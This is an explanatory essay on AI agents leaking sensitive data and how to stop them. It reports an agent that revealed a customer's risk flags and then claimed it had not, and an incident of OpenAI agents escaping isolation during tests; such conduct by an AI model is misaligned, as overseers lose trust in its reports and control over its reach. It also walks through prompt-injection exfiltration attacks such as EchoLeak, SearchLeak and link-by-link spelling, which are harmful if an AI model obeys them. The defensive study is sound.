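The two runs may have completely different untrusted text in memory but must start with the same trusted data and receive the same typed instructions. An attack therefore has to get past the person at the screen, whose ability to judge it depends on what the screen shows.

The approval screen has to show the exact content, because an agent's description of a message can leave out the sentence that matters. An approval of "the engineering summary" could cover anything the agent later puts under that name. PerMIT avoids this by tying each approval to the exact characters shown.

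The approver must also see the recipient, and the approval must cover the content and the recipient together. PerMIT's approvals don't link the two. Once a user approves a value for a tool, the agent may reuse it with that tool at any time and for any purpose. Suppose the head of HR approves the sentence "The average engineering salary is $84,000" for an email to the board. The next day, the head of HR approves a recruiter's address so that the agent can send a job advertisement. Both values are now approved for the email tool, so PerMIT's rules would let the agent send the salary sentence to the recruiter without asking. One-time releases like those in Agent libOS are safer here because they tie the content to its destination.

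Finally, the screen should show which untrusted material led to the request and which untrusted data went into the figure. A message sending the average to "a salary survey" looks routine unless the head of HR knows that the request came from the recruiter's web page. The benefits supplier's attack produced a plausible average of $84,500, so seeing the exact number would not have revealed the attack.

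Ordinary software should compile this information from the labels. If the agent writes the explanation after reading the recruiter's page, the page can influence the case for approving the request. PerMIT's proofs also assume that the display is accurate. They don't show that the user's decisions are right, and a user who approves everything out of fatigue gives the attacker's text the same standing as the company's.

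Even a complete display doesn't satisfy the nonmalleable rules if the agent has already mixed the salaries with the recruiter's page. The draft is then both secret and untrusted, so nobody may endorse it. The company can avoid this by asking for approval earlier, while the request contains no salaries: "Send the board the average salary of these twelve people." Once the head of HR has checked the names and the recipient, payroll software can calculate the average from the trusted salary file and put it into the message.

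## Attacks on release channels in AI agents

The company can stop an AI agent from leaking salaries only if its software recognizes every way the agent can send data out. Email is an obvious one. Loading a picture is less obvious because it looks like receiving data. But to load a picture, a browser sends the picture's address to the website that hosts it, and websites commonly log those addresses, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains. If an attacker gets an agent to put Ana's salary in the address of a picture on the attacker's site, the attacker can read it in the site's log as soon as any browser loads the picture.

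### EchoLeak: the attacker chooses the content

In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee a single email. The employee didn't have to click on anything. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the discoverers' account of the attack:

1. The outsider sends an email whose instructions read as if they were for the employee. Microsoft's filter for prompt injections lets it through.
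2. The employee later asks Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot looks for relevant material and picks up the email along with internal files. The email covers many common office topics, so it matches many questions.
3. Copilot follows the email's instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information in its context and writes it into the address of a picture in its answer. Copilot normally removes links to outside sites, but its filter misses this format.
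4. The employee's browser tries to load the picture. It accepts pictures only from approved domains, so the address points to a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list. That service fetches any address it receives, and so passes the data on to the attacker's server.

The trusted Teams service served as the release channel. Microsoft had approved it as a source of pictures, but nobody had approved it for publishing company files.

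The attacker controlled what Copilot's answer would reveal, although the employee chose when to ask the question. The attacker didn't need to know which secrets the company had, because Copilot selected one. The benefits supplier who copied Ana's salary into the average laundered a secret in a similar way, though that channel, unlike Copilot's, was meant to release something. A system that tracked labels would have marked Copilot's answer as both secret and untrusted, and refused to send any part of it outside the company.

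Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Security made it public in June. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), drawing on public reports, says Copilot now removes from outside material any embedded pictures and the type of link that its filter had missed. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations.

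The first change closes a known route. The second deals with the cause, because an email that Copilot never reads can't influence its answers, but it also prevents Copilot from helping with that email. Reddy and Gujral expect a stricter list of picture sources would have stopped the automatic leak even after the earlier safeguards failed. They ran no experiments, but this seems right because the attack depended on one approved service that would forward anything.

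### SearchLeak: the attacker triggers the release

A year later, the security company Varonis found another such service. Its *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack in which an employee clicks a link to Microsoft's own website. The link contains a request, which Copilot's search page carries out as soon as it opens. Copilot then finds an email and puts its subject line, where security codes often appear, into the address of an image. Bing's image search passes that address on to the attacker.

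An attacker using EchoLeak had to wait for the employee to ask Copilot something. In SearchLeak, the attacker's link started the search, so the attacker controlled both whether a release happened and what it contained. Stripping pictures from incoming email could not have prevented SearchLeak, because the instructions arrived in a link.

Copilot had a safeguard that turned pictures in its answers into harmless text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser loaded the picture while the answer was still appearing, so the data left before the safeguard ran. Microsoft has since fixed this flaw too.

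In *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, Microsoft (2025) notes that planted text could leak a single bit by making an agent use a tool or not, if the attacker can observe the effect. For example, the recruiter might get the payroll manager's agent to accept a meeting invitation only if Ana earns more than $100,000. The acceptance contains no salary data, so checking its wording would not reveal the leak.

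Microsoft assumes that some prompt injections will succeed, so it uses ordinary software to block known ways of sending data out and asks the user to approve some of the remaining actions. Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, for instance, but the user has to send it. Approval works less well against a one-bit leak, because the payroll manager would see a normal reply to a normal invitation. It would be safer to let the agent answer invitations only in sessions where it has not read the salary file.

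### Repeating and splitting requests

To prevent leaks through web addresses, Anthropic let its Claude assistant open only addresses that the user had typed, that a web search had returned, or that were linked from a page Claude had already opened. Planted text therefore could not get Claude to write a secret into a new address, but it could still lead Claude to follow existing links. Willison (2026) described in July how Ayush Paul had used this exception. Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter, and planted text led Claude to spell out the user's name by following one link after another. Paul also obtained the user's home city and employer.

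Claude's choices among these addresses revealed the data, even though it wrote none of them. Choosing one of 26 links can reveal up to 4.7 bits (log₂ 26), so ten choices can reveal up to 47 bits, enough to spell any ten-letter name. Anthropic said it had already found the problem itself, and it stopped Claude from following links on the pages it opens. Capping the number of links Claude could follow would have been a weaker fix, since a few links are enough to reveal a short name.

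An attacker can also split a release among several agents. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one agent that retrieves sensitive data, a second that rewrites it and a third that sends it out. Someone who checks each step separately may find nothing wrong, just as someone who checks two averages separately may not notice that together they reveal the salary of an employee who left.

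The SafeFlow system labels the original request and carries the labels through every message and tool call. It holds back irreversible actions, such as sending an email, until it has applied a fixed set of rules to the whole path. If protected data would reach an outside recipient, SafeFlow blocks the final step.

On four benchmarks, SafeFlow cut the average share of attacks that succeeded from 69.3% to 12.7%. The benchmarks also include harms other than leaks, such as running dangerous code, so 12.7% is not a leak rate. The agents still completed 89–92% of harmless tasks, compared with 94–97% without SafeFlow. Dai and colleagues also reworded the harmful requests using known jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safety training), and 19–32% of these succeeded. SafeFlow relies on a language model to assign the first labels, and its rules can't follow a label the model failed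 to assign.

### Approved addresses with unknown readers

Software can miss a release because the data is going somewhere that looks safe. Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, describes four more cases from 2025 and 2026:

- Anthropic's Claude Cowork could send data only to approved domains, but these included Anthropic's own. Researchers got it to upload a user's files to Anthropic under an attacker's account.
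- The email assistant Superhuman could load pictures from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms. Planted text made it submit the contents of private emails to an attacker's form.
- Salesforce had left an expired domain on its approved list. Researchers registered the domain and received customer data from its agent.
- Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without asking for approval. Pictures in those emails could leak data when the user opened them.

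A domain doesn't identify who will read the data sent to it, because Anthropic stores files for many customers and almost anyone can create a Google form. A check based on Myers and Liskov's labels would have had to establish whose account or form would receive the data.

OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a safeguard called Safe Url, which is designed to detect when an agent would send a third party something it learned in the conversation. When it does, it either blocks the action or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

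### Requests that don't look like requests

All these attacks rely on an unguarded route or on planted text that redirects the agent. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (September 2026), Shim, Karim and colleagues showed that an attacker may need neither. Their attacks consist of ordinary requests, which an agent can fulfill with its usual tools.

In the main example, Jane's agent has access to the mental health diagnoses of a man called Mark, and his ex-wife Emily wants them. The agent follows careful written instructions called SPR-D₂, which other researchers had produced with an automated search that alternately improved the attacks and the defenses. When someone requests information, the agent must check who they are, ask Mark for consent and wait for a reply from his own account.

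Shim and colleagues tried three ways around these instructions:

- **Shared work:** Emily invites the agent to fill in its part of a shared document. The agent treats this as collaboration, so it never starts the consent procedure.
- **Cleaning up:** Emily gives the agent a list of true and false statements about Mark and asks it to delete the errors. The agent writes nothing secret, but the statements it leaves are the true ones. Emily has to know enough about Mark to include some true statements.
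- **Two channels:** Emily asks by email for a one-word confirmation, while a shared page asks for the details. The agent doesn't connect the two, so its consent procedure doesn't cover the page.

The table shows the average share of protected items that leaked across 105 scenarios, each run three times. SPR-D₁ is an earlier, simpler version of the instructions, and FlowSeal is Shim and colleagues' own defense.

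| | SPR-D₁ | SPR-D₂ | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older attack: forged consent | 3.4% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Older attack: emergencies and other excuses | 3.6% | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Shared work | 31.8% | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Cleaning up | 54.7% | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Two channels | 13.3% | 43.8% | 2.2% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 75.9% | 44.7% | 72.4% |

SPR-D₂ was better than SPR-D₁ at stopping the attacks that the search had anticipated, but much worse at stopping new ones. Another round of the search barely helped. With the resulting instructions, leakage under the new attacks was still 39.7–69.7%. Shim and colleagues conclude that every additional check is useless if the agent doesn't realize that someone is asking for information. The attacker writes much of the conversation that the agent uses to judge this, and can therefore influence the judgment that the defense depends on.

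### FlowSeal

FlowSeal moves the check out of the conversation. Before the agent starts work, someone registers each sensitive record with its owner and the people who may receive it, or software fills this in from contact lists and file permissions. Ordinary code then intercepts every call to a tool that writes or shares something:

1. If the owner trusts the recipient, the call goes through. If the recipient is on a blocked list, it doesn't.
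2. For anyone else, the code looks up which protected records the agent may have used and the recipient may not see. A summary of several records needs authorization for all of them.
3. If there are any such records, the code sends them and the proposed text to a separate language model, which never sees the conversation. That model answers with one word, "safe" or "blocked".

The agent can also ask the owner for consent and check a draft before sending it. These functions help it finish its work, but the interceptor runs whether or not the agent uses them.

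For content *c* and destination *d*, FlowSeal's rule is that the agent may write *c* to *d* only if

label(*c*) ⊑ label(*d*) or declassify(*c*, *d*) = safe

The declassify function is instructed to return "safe" only if nothing in the text derives from a protected record, as with the payday notice. Despite its name, it doesn't authorize the release of a secret, so the engineering average would still need the owner's permission.

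Across eight kinds of attack, FlowSeal leaked 0–3.3% of protected items. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the 75.9% completed by SPR-D₁, the most useful of the five defenses it was compared with. Filtering the agent's output with a language model was not enough by itself. FAN-LCF, which did this, leaked 54–64% under the three new attacks and completed only 25.1% of harmless tasks.

The main tests used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent. With two other models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the shared-work attack leaked about 60% under SPR-D₂ and less than 2% under FlowSeal. Newer models might recognize more of these requests as attacks, but they would still be judging a conversation written by the attacker.

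Shim and colleagues also ran a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts that contained invented data. They compared FlowSeal with PrivacyChecker, which asks a language model whether each disclosure is appropriate but can't block it. The cleaning-up attack leaked 34.7% of protected items under PrivacyChecker and none under FlowSeal. In one run, PrivacyChecker approved a disclosure because the attacker's page described it as coordination of medical treatment.

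FlowSeal is much better at blocking releases than at making them. The harmless tasks asked only for general advice, so the agent didn't need protected information to complete them. In a separate test with legitimate requests and an owner who would consent if asked, the agent shared the records in only 32.7% of cases with FlowSeal, compared with 61–86% under four of the other defenses. This was partly because the agent asked for consent less often with FlowSeal. An agent like this might never ask the head of HR to approve the engineering average.

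### What the theorem leaves open

Shim and colleagues prove that nothing derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorized recipient unless the separate model wrongly classifies it as safe. The theorem guarantees that the check happens, but not that its result is correct.

Both security and usefulness depend heavily on that answer. When the researchers replaced the model with a rule that always answered "safe", the shared-work attack leaked 24.9% of protected items. With a rule that always answered "blocked", the agent completed no harmless tasks, yet the attack still leaked 1.3%. Wrong "safe" answers can't explain that leakage. The separate model that scored the runs may have made mistakes, or some data may have left by a route that the theorem doesn't cover.

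The separate model can miss a secret that the agent has reworded or spread over several messages that each look harmless. It can also be inconsistent. In one run it approved a vague rewrite when the agent submitted it for checking, then blocked the same text when the agent tried to post it. The model also can't protect a record that nobody registered, which is how one attack obtained a health detail.

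Even if the separate model never sees the conversation, an attacker may still reach it through wording in the text it has to check. Shim and colleagues left prompt injection out of their study, so their low leak rates are not evidence that a model can safely give final approval to text an attacker helped to write.

The table pairs each kind of attack with the condition that would have stopped it.

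| How the attack works | Example | Condition that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker chooses the content | EchoLeak | Only trusted data determines what the system releases |
| The attacker triggers the release | SearchLeak | Only trusted input determines whether the system releases anything |
| The data leaves before the check | SearchLeak | The check finishes before anything leaves |
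| The attacker repeats small requests | Claude's link-following | The system limits the total released, or untrusted pages can't offer the choices |
| The attacker splits a release among agents | The retrieve, rewrite and send example in SafeFlow | Labels follow the data, and the system judges the whole path before sending |
| The data goes to an approved address with an unknown reader | Claude Cowork | The approval names the person or account that will receive the data |
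| The agent doesn't recognize the release | Shim and colleagues' three attacks | Code outside the conversation sends every outgoing action to a check, and the check is correct |

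## Whether an AI agent may authorize a release

Some defenses for AI agents, such as FlowSeal and the judge that works with Geometric Information Flow, let a language model make the final decision. The company could go further and let the payroll manager's agent publish the engineering average without asking anyone.

A model can have four different roles in a release, and a mistake costs far more in some than in others.

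| Role | Salary example | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing a release | The agent drafts a sentence with the $84,000 average and asks to publish it | Little, if someone else checks the draft properly |
| Blocking a release | A model stops a draft that includes Ana's salary | A harmless draft doesn't go out, or a harmful one reaches the next check |
| Sending it to a person | A model passes the draft to the head of HR | The head of HR wastes time, or never sees a risky draft |
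| Giving final approval | A model publishes the draft | The secret is out for good |

The third role can include final approval. If the company publishes every draft that the model doesn't send to a person, the model is approving those drafts, even if the company doesn't call it approval.

### The State Department's cable review

US diplomats report to Washington in cables, and the State Department reviews the classified ones before they turn 25. Jeffery Charlston, who headed the reviewing division, described in an article for the American Historical Association (2023) how the department brought in machine learning:

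1. Data scientists trained a model on reviewers' decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996.
2. They compared the model's decisions on 1997 cables with those that reviewers had already made.
3. Reviewers went through a sample of 1998 cables by hand, and the data scientists retrained the model on the results to account for new topics and new sensitivities.
4. The model sorted all the 1998 cables in about 20 minutes, and people began checking its work.

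The model is a classifier, which puts documents into categories. It doesn't write text or use tools.

| Model's decision | 1998 cables | Share | Correct in the 1997 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 72,891 | 60% | 99.29% |
| Withhold | 1,427 | 1% | 81.43% |
| Undecided | 47,218 | 39% | |
| Total | 121,536 | 100% | |

"Release" meant only that the State Department had no reason of its own to keep the cable secret. Other agencies still had to decide whether their own information could be released, and the presence of that information in a cable caused errors by the model.

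The model also didn't need authority to declassify, because the president had already authorized the release through the 25-year rule for old records and the model was only looking for exceptions. It proposed what to release and what to withhold, and sent the rest to people, who made the final decisions.

### What the error rate would mean without human checks

Suppose the department had published every cable that the model marked for release. At the 1997 error rate, the number of wrong releases would have been

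72,891 × (1 − 0.9929) ≈ 518

This estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The 99.29% is the share of the model's release decisions that were correct. (It could also mean the share of releasable cables that the model found, but Charlston calls the model "overprotective" because of the 81.43%, which fits the first reading.)
- The model made mistakes on 1998 cables at the same rate as on 1997 cables, even though it had been through more training by then.
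- The human reviewers of the 1997 cables were right whenever the model disagreed with them.
- Nobody caught any of the mistakes before publication.

By the same method, the model would have withheld about 265 cables unnecessarily (1,427 × 0.1857) and the other 1,162 correctly. So of the roughly 1,680 cables that needed protection and that the model made a decision about, it would have released 518, or 31%. A model can be correct on 99.29% of its releases and still miss many secrets, because most old cables contain none. The model was cautious mainly in leaving 47,218 cables undecided.

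Spot checks would help estimate how common these mistakes are, but they would miss most of them. If reviewers read a random 5% of the cables marked for release, they could expect to find about 26 of the 518 mistakes, and the other 492 would go out. The department's reviewers also check every decision to withhold and every cable close to the threshold for withholding, so the mistakes most likely to get past them are the ones the model makes with high confidence.

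The US Department of State's *AI Pilot Results* (2024) reports that the model had reviewed 450,000 cables by June 2024. It also reports more consistent decisions and an 80% cut in the volume that people had to review, but gives no new error rate. In the 1998 run, the withheld and undecided cables alone made up 40% of the total, so an 80% cut suggests that the model now leaves fewer cables undecided. The model may have improved, or the department may be accepting less certain answers.

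The department also said that "humans will always be in the loop" to label training data, check quality, review uncertain cables and notice when topics change. A presentation to the Public Interest Declassification Board (2024) the same month described a design for defense records in which some exemptions "will always require human review", with software supplying the context.

### The Kennedy files and the rules on AI

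In June 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, said that AI had helped release tens of thousands of documents about the assassinations of John F. Kennedy and Robert F. Kennedy. The earlier practice was to have people look at every page, she says in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *DNI Transcript at AWS Summit* (2025). The tools were used partly to find material that might be sensitive for living relatives. Experts had expected the review to take many months or even years, according to The Week's *Gabbard says AI is speeding up intel work* (2025).

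President Trump had ordered the release, so the AI tools were again carrying out someone else's decision. But Gabbard didn't say who approved the final selection, and she gave no error rate. Latin Times' *Tulsi Gabbard Fed Potentially Classified Documents Into AI* (2025) noted that she also didn't explain the safeguards or how the tools determined what should stay classified. The episode is good evidence that officials are willing to use AI for this work, but it doesn't show how well the tools performed.

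The March 2026 notice from the Information Security Oversight Office deals mostly with where classified information may go. It tells agencies to keep the information off unapproved systems and advises them to consult their technology, security and classification staff before allowing it on any AI system. The notice doesn't discuss whether an AI system may make a declassification decision. It leaves in force the 2009 order, which gives that power to officials, so AI systems gain no new authority.

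The Pentagon may soon test how far officials can hand over this work. In October 2026 it announced a pilot of an Air Force system called ACME, to start within six months. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that, if the pilot succeeds, ACME will become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions. Designated officials have always made those decisions, and the quoted phrase could describe either a database of them or a system that makes its own. The Pentagon should settle which one ACME will be before the pilot begins.

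### Why old cables are an easier test

The cable figures don't measure how a model performs against an author who wants it to release something. The diplomats who wrote the cables in 1998 were not trying to fool a classifier the State Department built 25 years later, but an AI agent may have to judge a draft based partly on an email sent that morning by someone who is trying to get something released.

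Cables were also a convenient place to start because they have a fairly uniform format and the department had years of human decisions to train on. Charlston expected emails and their attachments to be harder. An agent's drafts have no comparable record of past decisions, and the agent can word the same secret in many ways.

An average error rate means little when an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a checker misses only one forbidden release in 100, and its mistakes are independent of one another. An attacker who tries 100 versions gets at least one through with probability

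1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A real attacker would do better than this by learning from each refusal.

### The case for letting an agent decide

The most practical argument for letting an AI agent authorize releases is the volume of records. In 2023 the State Department could review at most eight million pages a year. Barack Obama's presidential library holds 250 terabytes of digital records, and the department counts a terabyte as about 6.5 million pages. If all of it needed review, the work would take about 200 years at that rate. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon has a backlog of roughly 140 million pages on paper.

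These numbers strongly support using models, but agencies may be able to get most of the benefit without giving them final approval. The cable program cut the department's labor by more than 60% in its first year while people kept the final judgment. For pages that nobody will ever have time to read, the choice is between releasing some secrets by mistake and keeping a lot of harmless history secret. An official can make that choice for a whole class of old records, as the president did with the 25-year rule.

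A model may also be more consistent than a team of reviewers, although consistent decisions can still be wrong. The State Department reported greater consistency as a benefit, and Charlston wrote that the software had drawn attention to people's inconsistencies and errors. This benefit is believable for a classifier with fixed settings but less so for a language model, since FlowSeal's checker gave different verdicts on the same text. The Information Security Oversight Office notice lists changing outputs for similar inputs as a common trait of "open" AI systems, which include some chat assistants.

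People often make mistakes too. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action themselves let through about 40% of those seven. When a model reviewed each action, about 46% went through. A third group set standing rules in advance, such as "never" or "ask me" for sending information, and about 60% went through.

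Human approval was far from reliable, but the model was no better. The study is weak evidence about releases, since the actions included purchases and deletions and the participants weren't protecting their own data. The agent also overreached without an attacker's help.

### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve too many requests stop reading them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and Perplexity call this problem, known as approval fatigue, a core vulnerability. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, participants described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

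Some people turn off the prompts that ask them to approve an agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved prompts that didn't show what the action would do. For example, approving a command to run a script authorizes whatever is in the script.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a person more often can therefore make a system less safe. It compares a guard that asks five times with one that asks hundreds of times. To see how the second could do worse, suppose one harmful release is hidden among the agent's requests. (The catch rates here are invented.)

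| | Guard that asks 5 times | Guard that asks 300 times |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it passes the harmful release to a person | 80% | 100% |
| Chance that the person then catches it | 95% | 50% |
| Overall chance of catching it | 76% | 50% |

This is a good argument for asking less often but a weak one for letting the agent decide, because the company can also cut requests by working from public data, fixing the form of the output or approving a whole series of reports at once.

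Fatigue doesn't fully explain why people let overreach through. In Yan's study, people with standing rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts, against 18.0 for those asked to approve each action, yet they let through more overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 themselves. Yan cautions that the three designs differed in several ways, so the study can't isolate the cause.

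The content of an approval prompt probably matters as much as the number of prompts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. A second average looks harmless to an approver who doesn't remember the first. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that human oversight is meaningful only if people can see what is happening without going through the agent. An approver who reads only the agent's account of a release is already relying on the agent's judgment.

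### The case against

An attacker may control part of what the agent reads, and so influence its decision. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes from years of attacks on AI models that persistent attackers will always get past defenses that rely on a model's own judgment. That they will always succeed is a conjecture, but the record supports a weaker version of the claim. The paper also examines eleven real attacks on agents and finds that all of them broke rules about where information may flow.

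People can be manipulated too, and the paper lists human mistakes among the causes of two of the eleven attacks. But an attacker can often practice on the same model thousands of times before the real attempt, which isn't possible with the head of HR. The head of HR may also know things that aren't in the agent's context, such as that the company never sends pay data to that recruiter.

The agent itself may be the attacker. The paper cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents got around their isolation during internal tests and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent whose task depends on getting data out shouldn't decide whether that data may leave.

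Models also repeat their mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 10% of secrets independently, both miss only 1% (0.1 × 0.1). A second copy of the same model may miss nearly the same 10% as the first. Charlston wrote approvingly that the cable software "simply multiplies the results of initial human review", but it also multiplies the reviewers' mistakes. Even a stronger model from the same company missed the same leaks as Clio's privacy grader.

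Human reviewers share blind spots too, because they learn from the same manuals and from one another. A model's mistake is easier to correct everywhere, since the developers can retrain it once. This helps with work in progress, but retraining can't recall what the model has already released.

The last objection is that nobody is accountable for a release that only a model approved. If Ana's salary appears in the report, the payroll manager can say that the agent decided, and the agent can't lose its job or compensate Ana. Gabbard's account of the Kennedy files shows how easily responsibility can become unclear, because it doesn't identify who gave final approval.

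An organization can deal with this by making a named person responsible for everything the model approves. That works if the person chose the rule, understands what it allows and can change it. Yan's participants mostly chose "ask" when they could have decided in advance, which suggests that people are reluctant to commit themselves this way. A person responsible for 100,000 approvals they never saw may take the blame without having had any control.

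### How agents handle sensitive data without an attacker

In June 2026, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea published *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues), a joint test of how agents handle sensitive data during ordinary office work. The test covered three unnamed models and twelve tasks, with no prompt injections. Each institute built its own version of the tasks and ran each model ten times on each task, for a total of 720 runs.

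Several tasks required the agent to write a document based on existing records. In one, it had to send a summary of a business meeting to everyone who attended. The notes included a remark, meant only for the agent's own side, about possibly suing the other company. In another, it wrote public help pages from customer support records.

The table gives the results from Singapore's setup, excluding 17 runs that hit a length limit. A run counts as fully safe only if the agent met every safety condition for the task.

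| Model | Tasks written by | Fully correct | Fully safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Singapore | 38.3% | 51.7% | 16.7% |
| B | Singapore | 58.3% | 100% | 58.3% |
| C | Singapore | 50.0% | 55.0% | 23.3% |
| A | South Korea | 71.4% | 46.4% | 21.4% |
| B | South Korea | 74.5% | 60.0% | 36.4% |
| C | South Korea | 65.4% | 36.5% | 19.2% |

In South Korea's setup, the share of runs that were both fully correct and fully safe was 15.0–35.0%.

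The models did much better on individual conditions, meeting 80–100% of them. But one bad sentence is enough to leak a secret. Model C met 86.9% of the safety conditions in Singapore's tasks, which had about five conditions each. If its failures had been independent, it would have met all five about half the time (0.869⁵ ≈ 0.50), close to the 55% in the table.

The agents were good at spotting passwords and other obvious secrets but did worse when the sensitivity of a fact depended on who would read it. When a pushy customer asked about a late laptop, models A and C completed every part of the task in Singapore's setup but never had a fully safe run. In South Korea's runs of the help-page task, model A met all the correctness conditions but only 58.3% of the safety conditions.

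Agents sometimes disclosed information they knew they had to protect. One agent handling a refund noted in its reasoning that it must not reveal the customer's internal risk flags. It then listed those flags in a message to the customer and afterwards reported that it hadn't revealed them. A company that relied on the agent's report would have recorded the message as a safe release.

Model B had a perfect safety score on Singapore's tasks, so these failures aren't inevitable. But it scored only 60% on South Korea's, so a company couldn't infer from one set of tasks that the model was safe on another. A fourth model played the user and graded the runs, and people checked only about 10% of them, so some scores may be wrong. The test is strong evidence against letting an agent approve its own messages, but since each agent judged its own work, it doesn't show how well a separate checker would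 do.

### How current designs divide the roles

*Agent libOS* keeps models out of the final decision. An optional classifier can examine a request, but its output has no field for "allow" or "deny". Its findings can stop the system from automatically granting a low-risk request or send the request to a person, but they can't approve a request or permanently refuse one. The system automatically grants only requests for a fixed list of operations that read and compare data, and only when the request already satisfies every ordinary rule.

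For a payload *x* going to a recipient *s*, the release rule is roughly

allow(*x*, *s*) = match(*x*) ∧ (cleared(*s*) ∨ approved(*x*, *s*)) ∧ integrity(*x*) ≥ minimum

- match(*x*) means that the sources and labels on record are the true ones.
- cleared(*s*) means that the recipient may already receive data this sensitive.
- approved(*x*, *s*) means that a person has approved this exact payload for this recipient, once.
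- The last condition requires the data to be trustworthy enough for the operation, and human approval can't waive it.

No part of the rule depends on a model's judgment. If a crash leaves it unclear whether the message went out, the approval counts as used, so the agent can't send the message again without a new approval.

In tests on 33 tasks, the system allowed none of the 119 unauthorized effects the researchers checked for and made no wrongful denials. This is evidence that the software enforces its rules, but it doesn't show that people approve the right releases, and most of the remaining risk lies in those approvals.

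In SafeFlow, the multi-agent system from Dai and colleagues, fixed rules also make the final decision. A model's explanation can supply evidence but can't remove a warning label. The rules allow a risky action only if the task requires it and the recipient is authorized. They wrongly blocked 4.6–7.2% of harmless tasks across four benchmarks, and the system added about nine seconds to each harmful workflow.

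But models write much of the record that SafeFlow applies its rules to, including the first labels, so a model can cause a release without approving anything, by failing to apply a label. *Agent libOS* is less exposed because the software maintains the labels, although someone still has to label the original files correctly.

Microsoft's Agent Framework includes an experimental version of FIDES that lets developers choose what happens when an action breaks a rule. It blocks the action by default. Developers can instead have it ask the user, who sees the tool's name and the label that caused the problem, and can override the block. Microsoft suggests blocking for production systems in low-trust settings, and user prompts for interactive use and testing.

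That setting can let the wrong person declassify data. If the payroll manager's agent tries to post the engineering average, the payroll manager gets the approval request, although only the head of HR may release the figure. Microsoft acknowledges that its approvals are "coarse" and plans to explain better why the user is seeing a request. That would help, but the request must also go to someone with authority over the data.

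When a tool returns unlabeled data, the framework treats it as untrusted but public by default. If a developer forgets to label the salary file, the confidentiality check won't protect it, and only the rule against acting on untrusted data might.

| Design | Can a model block? | Can a model send a release to a person? | Who or what gives final approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department cable review | No: it proposes withholding, and people check | Yes | People, under the 25-year rule |
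| *Agent libOS* | Only automatic grants | Yes | Fixed rules, or a person for one exact payload |
| SafeFlow | Indirectly, through the labels it assigns | No | Fixed rules |
| Microsoft's framework | No: fixed rules block | No: fixed rules trigger the prompt | Fixed rules, or the user if the developer allows it |
| FlowSeal | Yes | No, but the agent can ask the owner for consent | A separate model, unless the recipient is already trusted |

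### Judging the four roles

An agent can safely propose releases if it cannot carry them out, but its proposals still influence the people who read them. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making* found that correct suggestions from a model made people more accurate at classifying documents. Since people were using the suggestions, a wrong one could mislead them. The company could have the head of HR judge some drafts before seeing the agent's recommendations, then compare the two.

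A model can also reasonably block releases, as an addition to fixed rules, but this has two weaknesses. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way when denied permission, so blocking one email does little if the agent can post the same text on a shared page. An attacker who can trigger a block may also learn a secret from a report's absence, so a model that has read untrusted text shouldn't be able to stop a scheduled release that trusted software prepared and the right person approved.

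A model's judgment may help most in choosing which releases to send to a person, because people's attention is limited. The company should still have fixed rules that send certain releases, such as any new use of the salary file, to a person whatever the model decides. The model can add cases that the rules missed, but it can't remove any. The person also needs more options than approving or rejecting a release. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand an action back so that someone can change it first. The head of HR could use this to round an average or remove a name.

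An agent shouldn't give final approval to free text based on protected data, especially if an outsider may have influenced the text or the request. Nobody has shown that a model can make this decision reliably against an attacker, and failures were frequent in the Singapore and South Korea test even when there was no attacker.

Letting an agent give final approval is safer when the owner has limited the possible outputs so tightly that even the worst one is acceptable. The engineer's agent can choose among eight meeting slots because the engineer accepts whatever the choices might reveal, singly or over many meetings. The head of HR could let an agent choose the week in January for publishing an average that trusted software has already calculated, if the choice of week doesn't depend on anyone's salary. In both cases the owner has authorized every possible release beforehand, and the agent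 only picks one.
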